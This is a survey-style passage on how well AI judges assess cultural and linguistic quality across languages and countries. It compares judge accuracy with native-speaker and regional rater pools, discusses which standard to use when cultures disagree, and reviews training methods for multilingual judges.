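*JuICE* contains 1,050 answers to everyday requests for stories, ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The answers are in English or the country's main language. Three models from 2025 wrote them, and a fourth corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes wouldn't distract readers from subtler faults.

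Two native speakers read each answer, highlighted every passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same separately. An error found by a reader stayed in the collection only if the other reader agreed, and an error found by a model stayed only if both readers agreed. This left 7,470 errors, about seven per answer.

Some of these errors are easy to check in a dictionary or an encyclopedia, but others depend on what something means to local people or whether it fits the situation. The table shows the share of errors that each of the six best judges found for five of the seven cultural and linguistic error types.

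| Type of error | Example | Share found, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | The Indonesian word for soybeans used for soy milk | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact | A degree program that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Too broad or too narrow | Equating religious activities in Indonesia with Islamic study | 28–47% |
| Wrong associations | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in a Javanese setting, where it suggests spirits and death | 25–55% |
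| Missing context | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

Missing context is probably the hardest problem for a judge to detect because there is no wrong phrase to flag. Detecting it requires knowledge of what a local reader would expect to find.

The next table gives overall results for six of the ten judges in the main test, all released by May 2026. A judge's passage counted as a match if the words it shared with a marked error made up more than 20 percent of all the words in the two passages.

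| Judge | Marked errors found | Judge's passages that matched a marked error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 46% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 48% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 55% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 59% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23% | 40% | 0.29 |

### Missed errors and invented ones

About half of the errors these judges reported were not marked in the collection, but many of those were probably real, because the collection is not presented as complete. People who checked the errors reported by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 agreed with 84 to 93 percent of them, depending on the model, country and language, but with only 64 to 87 percent of the errors reported by another person. The models' errors may have been easier to confirm, since more of them were plain mistakes, and well-worded explanations may have swayed some of the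 people checking. Even so, the figures in the third column don't measure how often judges invent errors.

The share of errors found probably also overstates how well some judges perform. The two models that helped build the collection reported more errors per answer than the human readers did. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.9, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.3 and the human readers averaged 2.3. A newer Gemini or GPT model is likely to find the same errors as its predecessor, which would raise its score. Among the errors that people had found, no judge caught more than 48 percent.

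In a simpler test in *JuICE*, judges had to decide whether a sentence contained any error. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85 percent of the sentences correctly but found only 24 percent of the faulty ones. The published rates imply that about 18 percent of the sentences were faulty, so a judge that approved every sentence would have been right about 82 percent of the time.

Scores for different countries are hard to compare because the answers contained different kinds of errors. Across 14 judges, including some smaller and regional models, the average F1 was lowest for American answers (0.21) and highest for Bangladeshi answers in Bengali (0.42). But the Bengali answers contained many more straightforward language mistakes, while half of the errors in the American answers were of the subtler kinds. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the judges know Bangladesh better than the United States.

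For both South Korea and Indonesia, judges caught a larger share of errors when the answers were in English than when they were in Korean or Indonesian. For Indonesia, the difference was about 7 percentage points for subtle errors and 3 for plain ones. Judges may therefore miss some errors because they have difficulty with the language, not because they lack cultural knowledge, although the English and local-language answers didn't contain the same errors.

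Regional models did no better. EXAONE-4.5-33B, for instance, scored 0.24 on Korean answers, half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.48.

### Looking the facts up

A developer could let the judge search for facts it doesn't know. *JuICE* tested this by having a model extract the cultural claims in each sentence and check them against Wikipedia or Google Search. Every unsupported claim counted as an error. The F1 score was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google, both lower than any judge's score in the main test.

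The method reported too many errors with Wikipedia, which had no entry for many ordinary things, and too few with Google. In 2,122 sentences, Google results supported a claim in a passage that local readers had marked as wrong. For example, one answer described *han*, a Korean idea of shared grief and sorrow, in an account of funerals. A search confirms that *han* exists and roughly what it means. But the answer presented it as grief for the dead, and Koreans use the word for a much broader feeling rooted in their history.

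### Stories about five African communities

Most judges give a score rather than marking individual errors. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with those of 19 representatives from five African communities. The scores were for 199 AI-generated stories about everyday life with diabetes, each with four short paragraphs and four pictures. The stories were in English, except those about Xichangana speakers in Mozambique, which were in Portuguese.

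The representatives and five AI judges used the same scale from 0 to 100 to score how well each story fit the community. The judges were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. In the table, agreement among representatives is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if they all give the same scores. The last column shows how far the judges' average scores were above or below the representatives' average.

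| Community | Representatives | Agreement among them | Correlation with judges | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 | +36 to +45 |

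A judge can give the right average score and still be poor at telling good stories from bad ones. GPT-5.5's average score for the amaXhosa stories was the same as the representatives', but its scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.28). For the Xichangana stories, the correlation was higher, at 0.51, but GPT-5.5's scores were 36 points too high on average.

These two faults need different remedies. Subtracting 36 points from every Xichangana score would correct GPT-5.5's average, but adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't help with the amaXhosa stories, because the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

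The judges' Xichangana scores would badly mislead anyone who used a cutoff. The representatives gave the stories an average of 24.5, which on the scale means weak or generic cultural content. The judges' averages were in the 60s, which mostly means that the cultural details largely fit. One representative objected that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian, and another that nobody would wear a hat to a medical appointment. The judges had the same scale but either missed such faults or gave them little weight.

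Language can't explain the contrast between the Luo and amaXhosa results, because both sets of stories were in English. Disagreement between the two amaXhosa representatives isn't enough to explain it either. If two raters agree at about 0.6, the reliability of their average is:

2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average would be at most the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. The judges' actual correlations were far lower.

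But with only about 40 stories per community, the correlations are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.03 to 0.54. None of the amaXhosa correlations was significant after Ochieng and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so the evidence that these judges can rank amaXhosa stories is weak, though this doesn't prove that they can't. Two people's views also can't represent those of all amaXhosa.

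The representatives' comments suggest why a judge might struggle. Some stories contained mistakes, such as presenting a traditional Xhosa dance as a food. Others had nothing obviously wrong but could have taken place anywhere. An amaXhosa representative said of one story that anybody from any culture could have told it. This lack of local detail is similar to the missing context in *JuICE*, the type of error that judges found least often.

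### When local people supply the answer

A judge that has a reference answer from local people only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) used this method for INDICA, a set of 515 questions about everyday life in India. They asked five people from each of five regions and kept an answer as a region's reference answer if at least four of its five people agreed on it.

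Gemini 3 Flash then compared answers from eight models, including its own, with the gold answers and labeled them correct, partly correct or incorrect. In a sample of 200, it agreed with human graders 87 to 88 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 97 percent of the time. So the judge made mistakes that people avoided, even when it was given the gold answer.

One difficulty is how to score extra information. The gold answer for West India says that people avoid wearing black on auspicious holidays. Models tended to add remarks about mourning, the new moon and particular weekdays. The judge's instructions allowed full marks only for answers without significant additions, so it had to mark these down. But the gold answer doesn't show whether the additions are true, and some may well be.

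This rule greatly affects the results. The eight models tested gave fully correct answers only 13 to 21 percent of the time, but half a point for each partly correct answer raised all their scores to between 50 and 53 percent. Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 simply explained too much.

A reference answer can also come from a different region than the one the question is about. People in North, West and Central India said that shops most often offer discounts during the festival of Diwali. People in the East said Durga Puja, and people in the South said Diwali and Pongal. A judge with "Diwali" as its only reference would reject "Durga Puja" as an answer about Kolkata, even though it is correct for that city in the East.

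Of the 132 questions with a gold answer in all five regions, only 52 (39 percent) had the same answer everywhere. The regions probably have more in common than this suggests, because the comparison was strict and counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different. However, 96 of the original 611 questions were dropped because people did not reach agreement within any region. A developer should therefore check that local people agree on an answer before writing a reference.

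A judge without a reference answer may rely on the customs of the best-known region. When a question didn't name a region, all eight models favored Central and North Indian answers. They chose Central Indian answers 25 to 29 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for an even split. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge built on one of them could well have the same bias.

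### When local experts write the rubric

Longer answers rarely match a single reference, so experts can instead write a rubric that breaks a good answer into points to check. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) uses rubrics for 70 questions about Egyptian Arabic and 33 about Iraqi Arabic. Native speakers wrote the questions and rubrics, then graded 302 answers from three models.

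One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The right names come from the notes' colors, red and green. The rubric gives 10 points for each name, 8 for explaining the colors, 5 for keeping to the question and 4 for natural Iraqi dialect, which makes 37 in total. It also takes off points for mistakes. Meta's Muse Spark earned none of the 37 points and lost 26 for six mistakes, such as giving the wrong slang name for a note. Its score was:

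(0 − 26) / 37 = −70.3%

A judge with this rubric can look for the two names in the answer without knowing Iraqi slang. But the line about natural dialect doesn't explain how to recognize it, so the judge still has to know Iraqi Arabic well enough to tell whether the answer sounds natural.

Five judges received the rubrics without the experts' verdicts. The table shows by how many percentage points their scores differed from the experts' on average, and whether they tended to be too high or too low. No judge graded answers from its own developer's model, so the judges didn't all grade the same answers.

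| Judge | Average difference, cultural questions | Average difference, linguistic questions | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | 9.2 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 | +6.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 | +2.0 |

All five judges' grades were further from the experts' on cultural questions, and four of the five judges were too generous. Abdoli and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is criteria that depend on unstated native knowledge, such as the one about dialect. This is plausible, but the published figures don't confirm it because they don't include results for individual criteria. Only one expert graded each answer, so we can't tell how much two experts would have differed.

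The judges also had more help than they would in normal use. The experts wrote the penalties after reading each answer, and only for mistakes they had found in it. The rubric for Muse Spark's answer already listed that answer's mistakes, and the judge only had to confirm them. A judge that accepted every listed mistake without reading the answer would have agreed with the experts on all the penalties. In practice, a developer writes the rubric before seeing the answers, and a new answer may contain a mistake that the rubric doesn't mention.

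A developer without local experts can at least describe in the prompt the kinds of cultural error to look for, though this can't give the judge knowledge it lacks. In *JuICE*, adding definitions and examples of each kind raised the share of errors that Gemma 4 31B found from 34 to 39 percent. But the share of its reported errors that matched a marked one fell from 60 to 52 percent, so F1 barely changed. When the examples showed only simple language mistakes and wrong facts, Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories.

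Even a good expert rubric is incomplete when the request is open-ended. If an expert listed ten popular Korean desserts, the judge could check an answer against them, but it couldn't tell from the list whether black garlic truffles are invented or a real dessert that the expert left out. A rule to reject anything not on the list would also exclude some real desserts.

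## Whose judgment is the standard when cultures disagree?

Korean readers can settle whether Korean bakeries sell black garlic truffles, but nobody can settle which of two condolence messages is better for everyone. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving grief time. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied translationese.)

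Requiring a judge to give the same verdict in every language assumes that an answer's quality doesn't depend on who reads it. That is true for arithmetic, but it may not be for politeness, offence, humor or advice about family. For example, a judge that prefers a secular condolence message to a religious one in every language is consistent, but its verdict is wrong for readers who wanted the religious one.

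### How much human raters differ

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, the same 104 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and 6 percent were "unsure".

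Safety experts labeled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 percent of them. On 30 percent of all the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A judge that always matched the majority would therefore agree with the experts on only 66 percent of the conversations, and it would look too lenient.

The other part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, reproduces one of them. The user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters might disagree about whether that reply is considerate or cold. Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on the American part and don't report how much raters in the two countries differed.

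Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, compared eight regions of the world. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. All the comments were in English, and all the raters said they read it well. To see whether people in a region share a view of their own, Davani and colleagues used a ratio from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*:

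group association = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

A ratio above 1 means people agree more with their own group than with outsiders. Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
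| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| India and Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| East Asia and Vietnam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Raters in six of the eight regions shared a distinct view, but only weakly. People in the same region agreed barely more than chance would predict, partly because Davani and colleagues picked half the comments for being likely to divide raters. Shared moral values could matter more than shared geography. The researchers also sorted raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about morality. In one group, the ratio of agreement among members to agreement with outsiders was 1.46, higher than in any region. In another it was 0.75, which means members agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

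Some comments split the regions evenly. For example, majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a complaint about transgender athletes and students offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. These splits are unreliable, however, because a region's majority may come from only three people, and raters within each region agree so little that three others could easily have reversed it.

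People also differ in which chatbot they like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked in English with 21 language models, all from 2023 or earlier, and rated the replies. Many chose controversial topics. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. The ranking also varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

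Disagreement within a single country is easier to establish. In the American sample, participants favored the most popular model only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside three others. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, preferred different replies.

The largest of these studies found hardly any difference between countries. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, such as one for story ideas, in a local language and chose among four replies. In most sets, the replies varied along one of two dimensions from research on values around the world: traditional versus secular, or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but these dimensions explained no significant variation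 between countries.

For such requests, a person's country is a weak predictor of which reply they will prefer. This result may not hold for more sensitive questions, such as whether to marry against one's parents' wishes.

### Real disagreement and careless rating

Raters who don't pay attention also lower agreement. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their original 123 American raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who marked a plainly harmless comment, such as a polite request to explain a point in more detail, as offensive.

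These checks catch only obvious cases and can remove honest raters. Someone who sincerely thinks all 350 conversations are safe looks the same as someone who clicked "safe" 350 times without reading. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from mistakes, badly designed questions and poor material.

A tester could learn more by showing some items to the same people twice. In an invented example, people match their own earlier rating 95 percent of the time, a compatriot's rating 75 percent of the time and a foreigner's 70 percent of the time. Of the 30 points of disagreement between people from different countries, about 5 come from inconsistent rating, 20 from differences between individuals in the same country, and only 5 from differences between countries. In that case, recruiting raters from more countries would miss most of the disagreement.

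Disagreement can also stay hidden when the answers are too alike. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the survey's requests in English, and nearly all the replies leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41 percent of the participants. When a model wrote four replies to the same request, on average only 15 percent of these sets of four included a traditional reply.

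A judge tested on such replies would rarely have to choose between the religious condolence and the secular one, so its agreement with raters would be weak evidence of cultural fit. Changing the prompt is an easy remedy. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies that reflect diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 percent.

### Two pools and one average

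Suppose two reference pools, A and B, label the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on 80 and disagree on 20. The table compares three judges that all get the 80 undisputed answers right.

| Judge's verdicts on the 20 disputed answers | Accuracy against A | Accuracy against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with A | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Sides with each pool 10 times | 90% | 90% | 90% |
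| Always sides with B | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The average must be 90 percent for all three because, with only two possible verdicts, every verdict on a disputed answer matches exactly one pool. The average therefore can't show which pool a judge agrees with more often.

Merging the pools can hide even more. If seven of ten raters belong to pool A and each pool is unanimous, A's view becomes the gold label every time. The first judge then appears perfect, and the third appears to make 20 mistakes.

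The same example shows how consistency can conflict with cultural fit. Suppose pool A reads the answers in English and pool B reads them in Swahili. To agree with both pools, a judge has to change its verdict on the 20 disputed answers when the language changes, so its flip rate should be 20 percent. A judge with a flip rate of zero will disagree with one pool or the other on each of those 20 answers.

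The judge should change its verdict on the disputed answers and no others, so having the right flip rate isn't enough. If it changed its verdict on 20 undisputed answers and on none of the disputed ones, its flip rate would match the ideal judge's, but it would be wrong in one language on 40 answers and its average accuracy would be 80 percent. For the exam questions and instruction-following tests described earlier, the right answer doesn't depend on the reader, so the flip rate should be zero.

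### Judges compared with American and Chinese raters

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with two reference pools. Its benchmark, VOIR DIRE, contains 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Half show American versions of a subject and half show mainland Chinese versions. Each image comes with a question asking for an opinion. A typical subject is convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality but people in mainland China expect to be fresh and reliable.

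Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, rated images on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters within each group agreed well, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups was −0.12. Both groups recognized which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about its merits rather than what it showed.

Three of the judges came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table gives the average distance, in points on the five-point scale, between their scores and each pool's.

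| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On the Chinese images, the judges' scores were much closer to those of the Chinese raters. Much of this is probably because the judges tend to give high scores. They gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the model. Even on images that the Americans rated 2 or lower, only 10 to 24 percent of the judges' scores were that low. A judge that tends to score high will match whichever pool of raters scores higher, which was the Chinese pool on most of the disputed images. On other images, the same tendency could bring the judges closer to the American raters, and Lee and colleagues accept that which pool the judges favor depends on the images selected for the study.

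They argue that a real cultural lean remains, because it persisted when they told the judges to answer as Americans. But even with that instruction, the judges gave low scores to only 22 to 27 percent of the images that the Americans disliked, so generosity could explain the remaining lean. Every judge's scores also correlated more closely with the Chinese raters' scores than with the Americans', which is better evidence because adding the same amount to every image's score couldn't cause that difference.

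Lee and colleagues then varied the prompt and compared the judges by origin.

| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt in English or Chinese | Correlations with the raters changed by less than 0.06 |
| Persona: answer as a typical American or a typical Chinese person | Distance from the pool that shares the image's culture was 0.81 with the matching persona and 1.09 with the other |
| Persona with more detail, such as age and social media use | Almost no further effect |
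| Developer's country | Chinese models leaned about 0.1 points further toward the Chinese raters |
| Five example ratings from one pool | On Chinese images, judges moved toward the Chinese raters, whichever pool the examples came from |

Naming the culture in the prompt was the only change that reliably moved judges toward a chosen group of raters, and it moved them only slightly. When told to answer as an American, only Llama 4 Scout ended up closer to the American raters than to the Chinese raters on Chinese images. Across all the prompts without examples, the smallest distance between any judge and the American raters was 1.26 points on Chinese images, compared with 0.59 on American ones. The developer's country had little effect, and the effect was not significant when Lee and colleagues used correlations instead of distances.

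Most surprisingly, adding example ratings raised the share of 5s by 4 to 7 percentage points but did not raise the share of low scores. Each set contained one example of every score from 1 to 5, which should have shown the judges how to use the low end of the scale. A developer who adds a few local ratings to a prompt can't assume that the judge will move toward local opinion.

The comparison uses only ten human raters, all between 24 and 30, whom Lee and colleagues recruited through university social media groups. They also chose many of the images so that the two pools of raters would disagree. Real populations are far less uniform than these pools, as the survey of 15,000 people shows. A smaller test with 60 real photographs gave a similar but weaker pattern, so the use of generated images probably doesn't explain the result.

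### One standard, several standards or the whole spread

A tester who has to choose gold labels can apply one standard to every answer, use a different standard for each community, or report the spread of ratings without treating any one rating as correct.

The case for a universal standard is clearest for facts and serious harm. Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania no matter who asks, and bomb-making instructions are as dangerous in Hindi as in English. A single standard can also protect people whose own community would outvote them. Kirk and colleagues ask whether every preference is a legitimate guide, since people may want things that harm themselves or others. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's tendency to flag more or fewer comments doesn't by itself justify different moderation rules for that group.

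The main objection is that somebody has to write the standard, and it may reflect the views of one place or profession while being presented as universal. For example, the safety experts whose labels differed so often from the American majority's were Google's own. Leaving the decision to an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models don't share one definition of safety. They agreed especially poorly on cultural sensitivity, where their interpretations also varied with the language.

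A separate standard for each community suits manners and customs, because an answer about them has to work for people in a particular place. It also gives the judge a definite rule to apply. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave two judges, a Gemma and a Qwen model, a country's documented norm and had them decide whether a response followed it. They agreed with human annotators on about 86 percent of 105 annotations, with a kappa of 0.72 to 0.73. But the annotators had read the same norm, so the agreement shows that the judges can apply a written rule, not that people in the country hold it.

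*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of country-specific safety and cultural tests, also reports fairly good agreement. On cultural items from South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany, kappa between three judges and human labels was 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 on attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Cultural questions aren't necessarily harder for a judge if the test makes clear which country's expectations apply.

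A community's judgment is hard to use as a standard when its members disagree. The Xichangana representatives who scored stories for Ochieng and colleagues agreed with one another far less than the Hausa representatives did, so their average is a much weaker standard. The choice of representatives can also leave people out. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of Americans pick a model for everyone. When 100 white participants chose instead of 100 representative ones, the average rating across the population was slightly better, but people who weren't white were worse off.

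Reporting the spread avoids declaring a winner. If 30 percent of raters find a reply unsafe, the tester records 30 percent instead of rounding it down to "safe". This suits matters of taste, and it can flag contested safety cases for review by a person. It takes many raters, however. With 70 of them, the standard error of that 30 percent is about 5 points:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 70) = 0.055

If 30 percent of people object to a reply, an estimate of that share from three raters has a standard error of about 26 points, which makes it almost useless. Even with an accurate estimate, a safety filter has to either show the reply or block it, so someone must choose whether objections from 30 percent of people are enough to block it.

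A single gold label can work for one criterion and fail for another, even on the same answers. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On how well the answers did the task, the judges agreed with people 88 percent as much as people agreed with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, the figures were only 58 and 66 percent. People also agreed less with one another on those two criteria, but their agreement with the judges fell much further.

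The table gives the choice of standard that fits this evidence best.

| What the judge assesses | Suitable standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One for everyone, with the place stated in the question | When shops in Kolkata offer the most discounts |
| Serious harm | One minimum for everyone | Instructions for making a bomb |
| Manners and local insults | One for each community, with the disagreement inside it | How a Japanese company should address a customer |
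| Taste and personal advice | The spread of ratings | A religious or a secular condolence |

### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

The language of a conversation is too broad a basis for choosing a community's standard, though it is convenient for developers because the software already has that information. It would group Argentina with Mexico and Spain, and Nigeria with India and the United States. Davani and colleagues' raters all read the same English comments, yet most regions still had distinct views. Even a single country can be too broad a group, as the regional differences in the survey of everyday life in India showed.

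Models may treat speakers of a language as if they all shared the same values. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and security-minded replies in Hindi, although preferences among Indian participants varied widely. Such replies would not suit a secular Hindi speaker.

Changing the language of a judge's instructions doesn't reliably change its standard either. In VOIR DIRE, switching between English and Chinese hardly changed the judges' judgments, while naming the culture had a larger effect. If the audience matters, the developer should describe it in the prompt, for example as older customers in Mexico City, and compare the judge's judgments with those of people who fit that description.

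## Can training or combining models make judges better in weak languages?

A developer whose judge is weak in Swahili or Basque can train it on examples of judging, give it more help in the prompt, or combine its verdicts with those of other models. All three cost less than having native speakers grade every answer. How well they work is less clear, because researchers have mostly measured the gains on translated tests or on answers that another model wrote.

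### Training on examples of judging

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, trained open judges of three sizes from Qwen2.5 models, using an existing English collection of training data plus new material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote instructions directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one for every score from 1 to 5, with an explanation in English. The gold label is therefore the intended score rather than a reader's opinion. To teach the judges to choose between answers, the researchers paired answers with different intended scores and treated the higher-scored one as better. Claude also wrote translations of graded quality for eight language pairs.

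The table shows results before and after training. The last column is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with human ratings of translated book excerpts in English, German and Chinese.

| Parameters | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 57.9% → 63.8% | 66.7% → 68.3% | 0.15 → 0.41 |
| 7 billion | 66.1% → 69.7% | 78.0% → 77.5% | 0.18 → 0.44 |
| 14 billion | 68.2% → 77.3% | 80.8% → 79.5% | 0.31 → 0.48 |

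The trained judges improved most clearly at judging translations, a task their training data covered directly. On *MM-Eval*, most of which isn't translated, all three sizes of judge improved, and the largest beat GPT-4o's 71.9 percent. The trained judges were particularly good at safety questions and at noticing answers that mix languages, but the original Qwen models were better at ordinary chat.

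### The risk of translated training data

Machine-translating English examples is a cheaper way to get training data. But then the best French answers in the training data all read like translations, and the judge may learn that good French answers sound that way.

Pombal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on the English collection alone and with different additions. For the last column, a small Qwen2.5 model wrote 30 answers to each request in French, Chinese and Hindi, and each judge picked the best one. Another AI judge, Llama-3.3-70B, compared the picks with reference answers from a larger Qwen2.5 model. The researchers used the results to estimate how often the picks would beat the small model's usual answers.

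| Added to the English data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Win rate of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.28 | 61.4% |
| Translated examples, three languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.22 | 66.5% |
| Examples written directly in the same languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.32 | 68.7% |
| Examples of judging translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.42 | 59.7% |

Translated examples did worse than directly written ones everywhere except on *M-RewardBench*, which is itself a translation. This would be expected if training on translated data made judges prefer translated text, but the evidence is weak. The gap on *M-RewardBench* is only 1.4 points, and the translated examples came from GPT-4 while the others came from Claude. In *MM-Eval*, training on directly written examples was barely better than training on English data alone. Claude's French may also read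 like a translation, so a fairer test would use examples written by French speakers.

### Seventy-two languages, mostly large ones

*mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) took most of its data from public datasets instead of generating it. The pool of more than 3 million examples included people's votes on which chatbot answer was better, translated exam questions and safety labels. GPT-4.1 wrote any missing rubrics, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced reasoning and a verdict for each example. The researchers kept the examples with correct verdicts, discarded those that a smaller model always got right, and trained Qwen3 models on 100,000 of the rest.

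The examples cover 72 languages, but about 95 percent are in languages from the two highest of the six resource classes. The three lowest classes have 33 examples across 21 languages, so any improvement in those languages has to come almost entirely from what the judge learned from other languages.

Training raised accuracy on *MM-Eval* by 1.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the model's size. On *M-RewardBench*, the gain was 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model but only 0.7 for the 14-billion one. Anugraha and colleagues also tested the models on IndoPref, a set of human-labeled comparisons between Indonesian answers, where training raised the largest model's accuracy from 73.2 to 74.1 percent. M-Prometheus 14B scored only 48.2 percent on the same test, although the Qwen2.5 model it was built from scored 70.0. A score that close to guessing may mean that M-Prometheus had trouble with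 the test's format.

The study also found that, when the prompt was in the answer's language, judges were more accurate if they reasoned in English than if they reasoned in the answer's language. But judges that reasoned in the answer's language improved the most with training, and they became more accurate than untrained models that used English throughout.

Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the judges' reasoning in their own language on a scale from 1 to 3. Training raised the average rating for factual correctness from 2.06 to 2.78 and for logic from 2.05 to 2.67. But these ratings don't show whether the speakers agreed with the verdicts, and *PRIMEAPE* found that a judge can argue well for an answer that people liked less.

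Training another model on mR3's verdicts gives better evidence that mR3 is useful. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way improved from 65.0 to 68.8 percent on exam questions in 44 languages. The questions have fixed answers, so a lenient judge couldn't have inflated the scores.

### An English reference beside the answer

Good reference answers are plentiful in English but scarce in Telugu. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a judge called Hercule to score answers to questions in another language using a reference answer and rubric in English. Hercule also explains its score in English. They trained a separate 8-billion-parameter version for each of six languages, using 100,000 examples per language that GPT-4o had translated from English.

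GPT-4o wrote 500 answers, each intended to deserve a particular score. Hercule's average kappa with the intended scores was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o as a judge. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A more informative test used ordinary answers from three other models. Three native speakers scored 100 answers in each of four languages, and the table gives the correlations with their average scores.

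| | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
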